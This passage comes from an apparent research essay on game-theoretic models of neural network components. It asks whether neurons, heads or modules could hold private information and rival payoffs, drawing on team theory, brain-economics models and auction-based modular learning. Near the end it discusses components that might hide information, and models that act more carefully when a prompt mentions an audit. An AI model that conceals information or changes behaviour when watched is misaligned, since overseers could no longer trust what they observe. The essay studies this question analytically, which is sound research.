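Balduzzi notes a possible conflict, since a permanently inactive neuron has no regret and a player could therefore avoid regret by never being active. He replies that players do not control when they are inactive. A neuron's weights do affect whether it is active, but the gradient follows the network's loss, which does not reward a neuron for being inactive. If training instead rewarded each neuron for avoiding rounds with a loss, neurons might well learn to become inactive.

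*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) models training as a game in which the network's parts also face opponents. A protagonist at each neuron chooses the incoming weights, and all protagonists share one payoff, the negative of the loss. For each training example, an antagonist chooses a straight line that lies on or below the loss curve. Further players do the same for the neurons' activation functions. If the loss is z² and the network's output z is currently 3, the antagonist's best line is 6z − 9, which touches the curve at 3. Its slope, 6, is the gradient a protagonist needs. The opponents are a mathematical device that supplies gradients and leaves the protagonists with a simple linear problem.

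Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that the Nash equilibria of this game correspond one to one with the points where training can come to rest, that is, where the gradient is zero or pushes against a limit on the weights. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, so it covers the ReLU only through close approximations. The game also led them to train networks with regret matching, a method borrowed from game-playing programs. It performed competitively and produced networks with fewer active connections.

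All the players in this game choose without knowing the others' choices. In an equivalent version, chance picks a training example and reveals it to the antagonist and its helpers, but not to the protagonists. Players with opposed payoffs then have different information, but only because a network must use the same weights for every example. No protagonist has anything to hide from another.

Players with identical payoffs have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate on the best outcome. Suppose two layers in sequence have one weight each, u and v, so that an input of 1 produces an output of u × v, and the target is 1. If both weights are 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. This is therefore an equilibrium with a squared error of 1, even though setting both weights to 1 would reduce the error to 0.

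### Neurons with payoffs of their own

Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention*, give neurons more individual goals. Each neuron controls its incoming weights, but its payoff is the size of its outgoing weights, which the neurons of the next layer control:

payoff = √(the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights)

If a neuron has outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.4, its payoff is 0.5. If the next layer doubles both weights, the payoff rises to 1. Neurons in the last layer have no outgoing weights, so their payoff is the negative of the network's loss.

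Neurons compete for attention in this game, and a neuron gets it best by providing something the next layer can use. The last layer's payoff is the loss, so what is useful to that layer determines what is useful in each layer before it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that as the steps become very small, and under some further conditions, each neuron's best response approaches a rule much like backpropagation, except that each neuron rescales the signal before passing it back. When all the scaling factors equal 1, the rule is ordinary gradient descent.

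The method reached 98.93% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.10% for backpropagation. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where the method reached 63.00% and backpropagation 75.61%. When the network learned five digit-classification tasks one after another, the method averaged 75.9% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for backpropagation, although results varied considerably between runs.

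A neuron in this game would lose by withholding useful information, because the next layer would have less reason to strengthen its connections to that neuron. A neuron that looked several steps ahead might gain by keeping the next layer dependent on it, but in this model neurons consider only the next step. The payoff is also specific to this training method, since ordinary backpropagation does not reward a neuron for large outgoing weights.

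*Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2026) applies game theory to neural activity rather than to learning. It models circuits like those in the brain, in which excitatory neurons raise the activity of others and inhibitory neurons lower it. The neurons influence one another continuously until their activity settles, if it does. When the two neurons in every pair influence each other equally, the activity moves towards a minimum of a single energy function. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons break that symmetry, so the paper assigns each neuron its own energy. The circuit can rest at the Nash equilibria, which are the states in which no neuron could lower its energy by changing only its own activity.

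This model does contain a conflict. Take one excitatory neuron with activity E and an outside input of 1, and one inhibitory neuron with activity I. Suppose the inhibitory neuron copies E, and its activity reduces E by the same amount. Then E = 1 − I and I = E, so both settle at 0.5. For activity between 0 and 1, the excitatory neuron's energy is

−E × (1 − I) + E²/2

which is −0.125 at this equilibrium. If the inhibitory neuron received no signal from the excitatory one, I would be 0, E would rise to 1, and the excitatory neuron's energy would fall to −0.5. On paper, the excitatory neuron would be better off if its activity were hidden.

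But the neuron has no action that hides its activity. The connection transmits whatever activity there is, and nothing in the model adjusts the connection to lower the neuron's energy. Betteti and colleagues derive the energies from the equations that already govern the activity, so an energy restates how a neuron behaves without independently explaining it. A transformer also lacks the settling process, since it computes each layer once per pass.

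| Model | Players | Whose payoff? | What the equilibrium describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Parallel layers | The network's error, plus each player's own weight decay | The target of standard training steps |
| Balduzzi | Neurons | The network's loss, when the neuron is active | Points that training converges to |
| Schuurmans and Zinkevich | Neurons and invented opponents | The network's loss, with the antagonist on the other side | Points where training can come to rest |
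| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | Neurons | The neuron's own outgoing weights, or the loss in the last layer | A training rule close to backpropagation |
| Betteti and colleagues | Neurons in a recurrent circuit | The neuron's own energy | Resting activity with fixed weights |

### Shared payoff, different information

In three of these models, each player's loss is exactly or nearly the network's loss, which makes training a team problem. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members share interests and beliefs but control different variables. He places team theory between the study of individual decisions and game theory. Marschak and Radner (1958) presented part of the theory in a discussion paper, *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, and published their book on it in 1972.

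According to Pratt and Zeckhauser, a central authority in such a team works out the joint distribution of what the members will observe, then specifies which messages each member should send and how each should act on its information. The members then automatically have an incentive to cooperate, within the limits and costs of communication. This resembles training, which uses many examples to set every component's rule in advance. But the authority picks the best rules, while gradient descent can get stuck, as in the example with two weights at zero.

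Heads A and B from the toy table can form a team. Head A reads whether the current word has a capital letter, and head B reads whether the word has occurred earlier in the text. The four combinations are equally likely. The network outputs the sum of what the two heads write. The target is 4 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error.

| Arrangement | What the heads write | Average loss |
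|---|---|---|
| Neither head reads anything | A total of 1 in every case | 3 |
| Each reads its own condition, with a rule chosen as if the other wrote nothing | 2 if the condition holds, 0 otherwise | 2 |
| Each reads its own condition, with rules chosen jointly | 1.5 if the condition holds, −0.5 otherwise | 1 |
| B also receives A's condition | B writes 4 if both hold, and A writes nothing | 0 |
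| B receives the reverse of A's condition and treats it as true | B writes 4 in the wrong cases, and A writes nothing | 8 |

In the second row, both heads use their information sensibly, but the total is 2 whenever exactly one condition holds. The loss is no lower than if one head had written nothing. Jointly chosen rules halve the loss without giving either head new information. The remaining loss of 1 comes from the informational asymmetry, because neither head can respond to the combination of conditions.

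Head A cannot gain from this asymmetry, because it has the same loss as B. That loss is 0 if A reports its condition truthfully, 1 if A doesn't send it, and 8 if A misreports it. If A always reversed the signal, further training could teach B to read it backwards and bring the loss back to 0. In any team, if the receiver makes the best use of truthful reports, a false report can't raise the shared payoff.

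A team may still do best when some members stay uninformed. Suppose that sending A's condition to B lowers the loss by 1 but causes interference that adds 1.5 elsewhere. The best rules then leave the message out. Every member benefits from this, though from outside it could look like secrecy. Such interference may explain much of the selective reading in trained networks, but nobody has measured how much.

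The conclusion depends on the shared payoff. *Incentives in Teams* begins with the team model, then considers organisations in which the payoff reflects the leader's goals. If the other members have different goals, they may gain by misreporting what they know.

### Weight decay and extra losses

Weight decay is one way the parts of a network might come to have different goals. In the cost function of Liu and colleagues, each player's cost includes only the penalty on its own weights, so its cost is lower if the others have the larger weights. In the example with the target of 10, both weights settle at 3.33 if each layer repeatedly adjusts to the other. Each layer's cost is then 22.2, compared with 20 if both weights were 4.

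Layer 1 could benefit from concealing its weight here. Suppose layer 2 had to rely on a report of that weight, and the report falsely gave it as 0. Layer 2's best weight would then be 5. Layer 1's best weight would be 2.5, and its cost would fall from 22.2 to 12.5, while layer 2's cost would rise to 31.25.

Ordinary training offers no such opportunity. The gradient for layer 2 depends on the network's actual output, which includes layer 1's actual contribution, so there is no report to falsify. Each update to layer 1 also treats the other weights as fixed, so it ignores any effect on layer 2's later growth. Each layer's penalty depends only on its own weights, so the separate losses produce exactly the same gradients as one total loss, the squared error plus both penalties. To create an incentive to conceal, a training method would need to update one layer using a signal that another layer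 can distort, and reward that other layer for the effect of the distortion.

Auxiliary losses are extra training goals, such as the load-balancing term in mixture-of-experts models. Liu and colleagues note that the players' error terms can differ when a network has several tasks. But if developers add the losses together and train every weight on the total, the components still share one payoff. An auxiliary loss could penalise a head for revealing something to later layers, and training would then hide that information whenever the penalty outweighed the benefit of sharing it. This would reduce the total loss that all the components share, so the head would gain nothing at the others' expense.

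If a network is trained on several losses and the gradient from each reaches only some of the weights, one component could reduce its own loss by raising another's. To do this through private information, it would also need an output that the other component relies on and information that the other could not get elsewhere. Modules rewarded separately could meet these conditions.

### Circuits that compete under one loss

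Circuits can compete even when they share a loss. Suppose two circuits each add a number to the output, the target is 10, and the loss is the squared error. Circuit 1 receives an input of 2 and circuit 2 an input of 1, and each multiplies its input by one weight. Both weights start at 0. Circuit 1's contribution grows four times as fast as circuit 2's, because its larger input doubles both the gradient and the effect of each change in the weight. With small steps, the error reaches zero when the contributions are 8 and 2. Without circuit 1, circuit 2's contribution would have grown to 10, but circuit 1 reduced the error that drives that growth.

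One could describe this as a contest for a limited resource, with each circuit's final size as its payoff. But circuit 1 would not benefit from hiding its contribution. If that contribution did not reach the output, circuit 1 would receive no gradient, and the error would stay large, so circuit 2 would grow faster. Circuit 1 can grow only by helping to reduce the loss.

If one circuit sabotaged another, for example by adding interference to its input, the loss would usually increase. Gradient descent responds to that immediate effect, so it would tend to remove the interference. Training would favour sabotage or concealment only if it favoured circuits for their size or survival, apart from their contribution to the loss, and responded to effects on competing circuits that appear only many steps later. The circuits would also need to be separate enough for one to survive without the other,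 and in real networks one head may be part of several circuits.

### The analogy with natural selection

Natural selection shows that strategic behaviour does not require choice. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps, so predators avoid them. The resemblance spread because flies that looked more like wasps left more offspring, without any fly choosing to deceive. So the lack of choice in a neural network does not by itself rule out components that behave as if they were hiding information.

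Selection produces such strategies because each fly's lineage has its own payoff, its number of descendants, and can gain when predators or other lineages lose. Standard training adjusts each weight according to its effect on one loss shared by the whole network, so the network's parts are more like the cells of a body than a population of flies. Liver and kidney cells carry the same genes and normally depend on the survival of the same body, so neither gains by misleading the other. Cancer is the exception, because a line of cells multiplies while harming the body.

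For the analogy to hold, training would have to copy, keep or remove each component according to that component's own score. *Game Theory Meets Statistical Mechanics in Deep Learning Design* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that partly does this. It treats neighbouring neurons as coalitions and scores each coalition by a payoff that rises with the neurons' activity. It then estimates each neuron's share of the credit with the Shapley value, a player's average contribution across all the coalitions it could join. Only neurons with high values pass information to the next layer.

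With payoffs based on activity instead of the network's error, neurons could be selected for being active rather than useful if the weights also adapted to the score over many rounds. For concealment, a neuron would also have to raise its score by depriving others of information they could use. Bouchaffra and colleagues do not report this, and their players cooperate by design.

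## Which models give modules both private information and rival interests, and do they fit a neural network?

The neurons in Bouchaffra and colleagues' model cooperate, but other models from economics, biology and computer science divide one mind or machine into competing parts, each of which has information the others lack. In some of these models, a part can gain by misreporting its information. They therefore show what a network would have to contain for its informational asymmetries to count as private information in the thick sense.

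### Cravings that only one brain system knows

Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, model the brain as two systems in conflict. A planning system, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, cares about the person's whole future. An impulsive system, associated with the paralimbic cortex, cares only about the present. The person works and consumes in two periods, and the impulsive system's payoff in each period is

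payoff = θ × u(consumption now) − work now

where u is the pleasure of consuming and θ is the strength of the craving. The impulsive system knows θ. The planning system knows only how likely each value is, but it can restrict the other system's choices.

If the planning system knew θ, it would allow more consumption when the craving was stronger. Because savings earn interest, it would also require as much work as possible in the first period, however much was consumed. It can't apply this rule without knowing θ, because the impulsive system could always report a strong craving. Brocas and Carrillo show that it should tie consumption to work in every period. Suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth 2 to the impulsive system under a strong craving and 0.5 under a weak one, and an extra unit of work reduces its payoff by 1. If each extra unit of consumption requires an extra unit of work,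 the impulsive system gains 1 by asking for more under a strong craving and loses 0.5 under a weak one, so it asks only when the craving is strong.

If the impulsive system exaggerates the value of consumption itself, the planning system should instead cap consumption. Brocas and Carrillo (2006) sum up this rule as "consume what you want, just don't abuse" in a working-paper version.

This is a game in Harsanyi's full sense, with θ as the impulsive system's type. Its fit to the brain is less certain. In slides on an early version, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) described the conflict between the systems and the asymmetric information as assumptions based on neuroscience. But they described the hierarchy, and giving the private information to the impulsive system, as modelling choices with no evidence yet.

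### Sharing a fixed supply

In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014) model a person doing several things at once. Three brain systems each perform one task, and a coordinator divides a fixed amount of processing resources among them. The coordinator knows how much a simple motor task needs, such as lifting an object. Only the system performing each of the other two tasks, such as recognising words or faces, knows how much that task needs. Each system's payoff depends only on its own task and falls as the gap between need and supply grows. The coordinator's payoff is the sum of the three systems' payoffs.

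For example, suppose the coordinator has 10 units, the tasks need 10, 5 and 4, and each system's loss is the square of its shortfall. The coordinator minimises the total loss by leaving every system 3 units short. But if it relies on the systems' reports, system 1 can do better by reporting a need of 8.

| Arrangement | System 0 (motor) gets | System 1 gets | System 2 gets | System 1's loss | Total loss |
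|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator knows all needs | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 27 |
| The coordinator trusts reports, and system 1 reports 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| The coordinator sets the best caps | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 29 |

The last row applies the solution that Alonso and colleagues derive. Each of the two systems with unknown needs has a guaranteed minimum, which is 2 units here if its need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A system that needs less than its minimum gets all it needs. One that needs more gets extra only if the other leaves part of its minimum unused, and in this example never more than 3.33 units. A system's report can lower the other's cap but can't raise its own, so a system gains nothing by exaggerating its need.

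Private information combined with rival interests raises the loss from 27 to 29. If the systems had the same private information but shared a goal and could communicate freely, each would report its need truthfully and the loss would be 27. Alonso and colleagues likewise attribute the misallocation in their model to the systems' self-interest, not to limits on communication.

Their model also predicts that a coordinator with full information would leave every task somewhat short of resources, so a person doing several things at once would do none of them perfectly. When needs are private, the person does easy tasks flawlessly and hard ones badly. When needs come from an unknown distribution, a system also receives more now if its task was demanding in the past. Alonso and colleagues report that these patterns match experiments on people and say that the patterns arise in their framework only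 when needs are private.

That is some evidence for private needs, but weaker evidence that the systems are selfish. Alonso and colleagues infer selfishness because neurons respond to features of one task and stay active as long as they get resources and the task is unfinished. Neurons would do the same in a brain whose parts all served one goal, if each part's job was to handle one task.

*Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* argues that a person's competing interests are not agents and cannot have utility functions of their own. In its account, there is one person with conflicting interests, who faces different rewards and punishments at different times. This is a reasonable warning against treating a brain region as a small person with beliefs and desires. But the economic models require only that some process adjusts a part according to that part's own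 score, as with the hoverflies.

### One purpose, conflicting parts

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if the system has a single purpose. Natural selection therefore need not remove conflict inside a brain, even though it acts mainly on whole animals.

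Suppose an animal should approach food only if the food is worth more than the danger around it, and each of its two modules can process only one of these cues. One module pushes towards the food with a strength equal to the food's value, and the other pushes away with a strength equal to the danger. If the food is worth 5 and the danger is 3, the animal approaches. The first module acts as if only food mattered and the second as if only safety did, but together they always make the right decision.

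Each module in this example also has information that the other lacks. Neither gains by misreporting it, because although their functions are opposed, selection shapes both for the animal's survival. If the food module doubled its push, the animal would approach food worth 5 even when the danger was 8, and selection on the whole animal would reduce the push again.

The same is true of components with opposed effects in a language model. Training set the mover head and the inhibition heads in the sentences about John and Mary according to the same loss, even though one could describe them as rivals over which name to write. The model completes the sentence correctly because their effects oppose each other.

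### Modules that buy and sell

Computer scientists have gone further and deliberately given modules separate scores. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade" algorithm, in which agents bid for the right to act on the current state of a problem and each winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous step. Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s also introduced new agents and removed those that had gone broke. It therefore came close to keeping or removing each component according to its own score, which ordinary gradient training does not do.

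Chang and colleagues wanted a market in which modules that pursue their own profit also solve the shared problem. Each module consists of a bidding rule and an operation that changes the current state. They chose the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If winning is worth 0.6 to module 1 and 0.4 to module 2, and each bids its value, module 1 wins and pays 0.4.

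| Module 1 bids | Module 2 bids | Winner | Price | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Module 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Module 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Module 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Module 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When both modules bid truthfully, the one that values acting most wins the right to act. If module 2 bids high enough to win, it loses money, and if module 1 bids too low to win, it gives up a profit of 0.2. Each module does best by bidding its own value whatever the other bids, so neither needs to know the other's value or can gain by concealing its own. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, module 1 would profit from knowing that 0.4 is the bid to beat, because it could bid 0.41 and keep 0.19. Whether a module's private information gives it a strategic advantage therefore depends on the auction's rules.

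The value of winning has to come from somewhere. Chang and colleagues link the auctions by having each winner sell the state it produces to the winner of the next auction:

profit = reward from the environment + next winning bid (discounted) − price paid

A module that brings the state closer to a goal can then earn money even if the goal is several steps away, because the next module will pay for a better starting point. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every module to bid the total reward the group can expect if that module acts now and the group acts optimally afterwards. The highest bid then comes from the best module to act, so this equilibrium also solves the group's problem.

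However, an auction that has an equilibrium with a good outcome can also have equilibria with bad ones. Suppose winning is worth 1 to module 1 and 2 to module 2, but module 1 bids 100 and module 2 bids 0. Module 1 wins and pays 0, and module 2 would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the module that values winning less keeps acting.

Linking the auctions creates another problem. Suppose the two highest bids in the second auction are 0.9 and 0.5. The winner of the first auction receives 0.9, but the winner of the second pays only 0.5, so nobody pays the remaining 0.4. The second winner could raise its bid to 5 without paying more, and the first winner's work would then seem to be worth 5. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their remedy is to create at least two copies of each module, so that the two highest bids are equal.

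Copies also discourage a module from bidding too high, but the bad equilibrium is still possible in theory. If one module bids 100 and all the others, including its copy, bid 0, none of them gains by changing its bid. Chang and colleagues therefore tested whether modules could learn good bids. In a simple problem with values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the modules with copies learned bids closest to their true values. In a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, groups without copies failed to find the best route. Copies were not always enough, because the learned bids were partly random and two copies seldom bid the same amount. The version that learned fastest paid the earlier winner the second-highest bid, so every payment matched what someone else had paid.

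The modules in these experiments learned only how to bid. Their operations were fixed actions, skills trained beforehand, or simple rotations and shifts of an image. Each bidding rule was itself a small neural network, so the players were whole networks rather than components of one. All the modules received the same state, and each one's private information was about how much winning was worth to it, much as an expert in a mixture-of-experts model has information stored in its own weights.

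The Conscious Turing Machine, a model by the computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum, draws on global workspace theory. Its processors compete to have their results broadcast, and the machine corrects those that bid too high. Researchers have found signs of limited capacity in the J-space, but no bids.

| Model | What each part alone knows | What each part competes for | What limits exaggeration |
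|---|---|---|---|
| Brocas and Carrillo | How strong the craving is | Consumption now, with little work | Extra consumption requires extra work |
| Alonso and colleagues | How much its task needs | Resources for its own task | Its report can't raise its own cap |
| Chang and colleagues | How much winning is worth to it | Profit from each auction | The price depends on another module's bid |
| Conscious Turing Machine | Its own result | A place in the broadcast | The machine corrects high bids |

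### What carries over to a network trained on one loss

The scarcity in these models has a clear counterpart in the limited width of a transformer's residual stream, which can't give every feature a clean direction. But Alonso and colleagues' coordinator has to ask the systems what they need, and gradient descent doesn't. It computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, without relying on a report from the component that contains the weight. Caps and auctions solve a problem that arises when only the component knows how useful it is.

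Chang and colleagues similarly write that the weights of a network trained by backpropagation share one optimisation problem and have none of their own, which makes it hard to interpret such a network as a society. The modules in their paper have separate interests only because it defines a separate profit for each one.

A mixture-of-experts router looks more like an auction, since it scores the experts and selects those with the highest scores, but the experts don't bid, pay or profit from being chosen. A bidding system could add information, since the router has to predict which experts will help. If each expert computed its own score and trained on the shared loss, a score that overstated the expert's usefulness would raise that loss, and training would correct it. If developers instead rewarded each expert for the number of tokens it processed, experts would gain by inflating their scores,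 and the system would need something like a second-price rule to remove that incentive.

Livnat and Pippenger's result carries over best to neural networks because it concerns a system with a single purpose. It suggests that a network trained on one loss could contain parts whose aims look opposed, and that this need not be a flaw in training. But the food and danger example shows that opposed functions alone don't give a part a reason to hide anything.

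### Three tests for a suspected player

These models suggest three questions about any component proposed as a player. Does it distinguish states that another component cannot? Does it have a payoff that can differ from the rest of the network's? Does its output depend on its audience or on the stakes?

To test whether two components, such as two heads, have separate information, a researcher would choose a fact that bears on what both of them do. They would train the same simple kind of predictor on each head's read-out and compare how well the predictors recover the fact. Because a head may ignore information that a predictor can extract, they should also collect pairs of texts that differ in the fact and check whether each head's output changes. If the second head's read-out predicts the fact as well as the first's and its output responds as strongly, the suspected asymmetry doesn't exist.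 It would also count against the claim if the difference appeared only after an artificial intervention and not on ordinary text.

Many pairs of components should pass this test, so it is a weak test of whether a component is a player. For example, the line-breaking circuits pass it relative to a component that can read only J-lens vectors, unless the prompt asks for the count.

The search for a separate payoff should start with the training method. If every weight follows the gradient of one total loss, the method itself gives no component its own score. If some modules receive separate rewards, as in Chang and colleagues' work, the design specifies the payoffs, and a researcher can look for cases in which one module gains while the whole system does worse.

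Training could also give a component a payoff that no one intended. Suppose a circuit usually makes polite wording more likely, which might lower the loss in most texts. A researcher could write texts in which the next word is clearly an insult, so that politeness raises the loss, and check whether the circuit still promotes polite wording. This alone would be weak evidence of a payoff, because a simple reflex would do the same. Stronger evidence would be that the circuit produced polite wording by different routes in different situations, including when the researcher had blocked its usual route.

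The researcher should also estimate the supposed payoff from some of the cases and use it to predict the circuit's behaviour in the rest. If a fixed rule with the same number of adjustable parameters predicts equally well, the payoff adds nothing. The energies that Betteti and colleagues assign to neurons are weak evidence of interests for this reason.

Testing whether a component is sensitive to its audience is harder. Within a single pass, a component receives nothing from later layers, so information about which of them will read its output can reach it only through the text or through training. To test the first route, a researcher could compare prompts that differ only in a sentence about who will check the answer or the consequences of a mistake. To test the second, they could train copies of a model in which a particular reader has no access to the component's output, much as Kerce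 and Fox removed some connections from their design, and compare what the component writes.

The output will almost certainly change somewhat, because a different text gives most components different inputs. The researcher would therefore need control prompts that add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The component fails the test if the control sentences change the output just as much, or if the change doesn't raise the component's supposed payoff. If a model answers more carefully when a prompt mentions an audit, that doesn't show that any of its components passes the test. If the model still becomes more careful after the researcher disables the suspected component, the change didn't depend on that component.

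A component that fails this last test could still be a player. In a second-price auction, a module that bids its true value has private information and its own payoff, but it bids the same whoever else takes part. Its bid depends only on what winning is worth to it, so we could detect it by varying the stakes but not the audience. If a component's output changed with its audience in a way that raised its own payoff, that would be much better evidence of strategic behaviour.

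### Players that training might produce by itself

Under the hypothesis of learned sub-agents, a network trained on one loss could develop a part that pursues its own goal. Training might favour such a part because pursuing the goal lowered the loss on the training texts. On other texts, pursuing the goal might no longer lower the loss, and the part might then use information in ways that do not benefit the rest of the network.

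Training would correct this if it happened often, but rare cases have little effect on the average loss. If the part raised the loss by 1 on one text in a million, the average loss would rise by only 0.000001, and a large training run might never remove the behaviour. The part would also have to keep lowering the loss on other texts, or training would not tend to preserve it.

The available evidence doesn't establish that neural networks contain parts with both private information and rival interests. Interpretability researchers have found circuits with distinct functions, which sub-agents would require, but ordinary specialisation also produces them. The most suggestive result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often argued for an option it had rejected, while "BUT" rose in the J-lens ranking. One part objecting to another could produce this pattern, but so could a single process that represented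 both the model's preference and the sentence it had to continue. Neither Wang's map of channels nor the J-space experiments tested for a component that promotes its own goal at the expense of the loss.

### What such players could learn about one another

If some components passed all three tests, whether they could cooperate would depend on the signals they received about one another's actions. The model's output text would come closest to public monitoring, because every layer can use the same tokens. Signals in the residual stream would differ more between components. Two heads that both read an on-or-off feature with slight interference would receive nearly identical signals, which George Mailath and Stephen Morris (2002) study as almost-public monitoring. Two heads that read mostly different directions would have private monitoring in the ordinary sense.

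To sustain cooperation, a player who punishes a defection needs to expect the others to recognise it too. In Wolitzky's two-round game, suppose a player gets a bad signal and believes the other player got one too with probability q. Its expected payoff is q from picking the bad option and 3 × (1 − q) from picking the good one, so it does better by punishing only if q is above 75%. With an on-or-off feature and little interference, q can be close to 100% for both heads, so the threat of punishment works. If the feature varies by degrees, q may be only about 50% for a head whose reading is just past a threshold. That head would do better to ignore its reading, so the threat fails.
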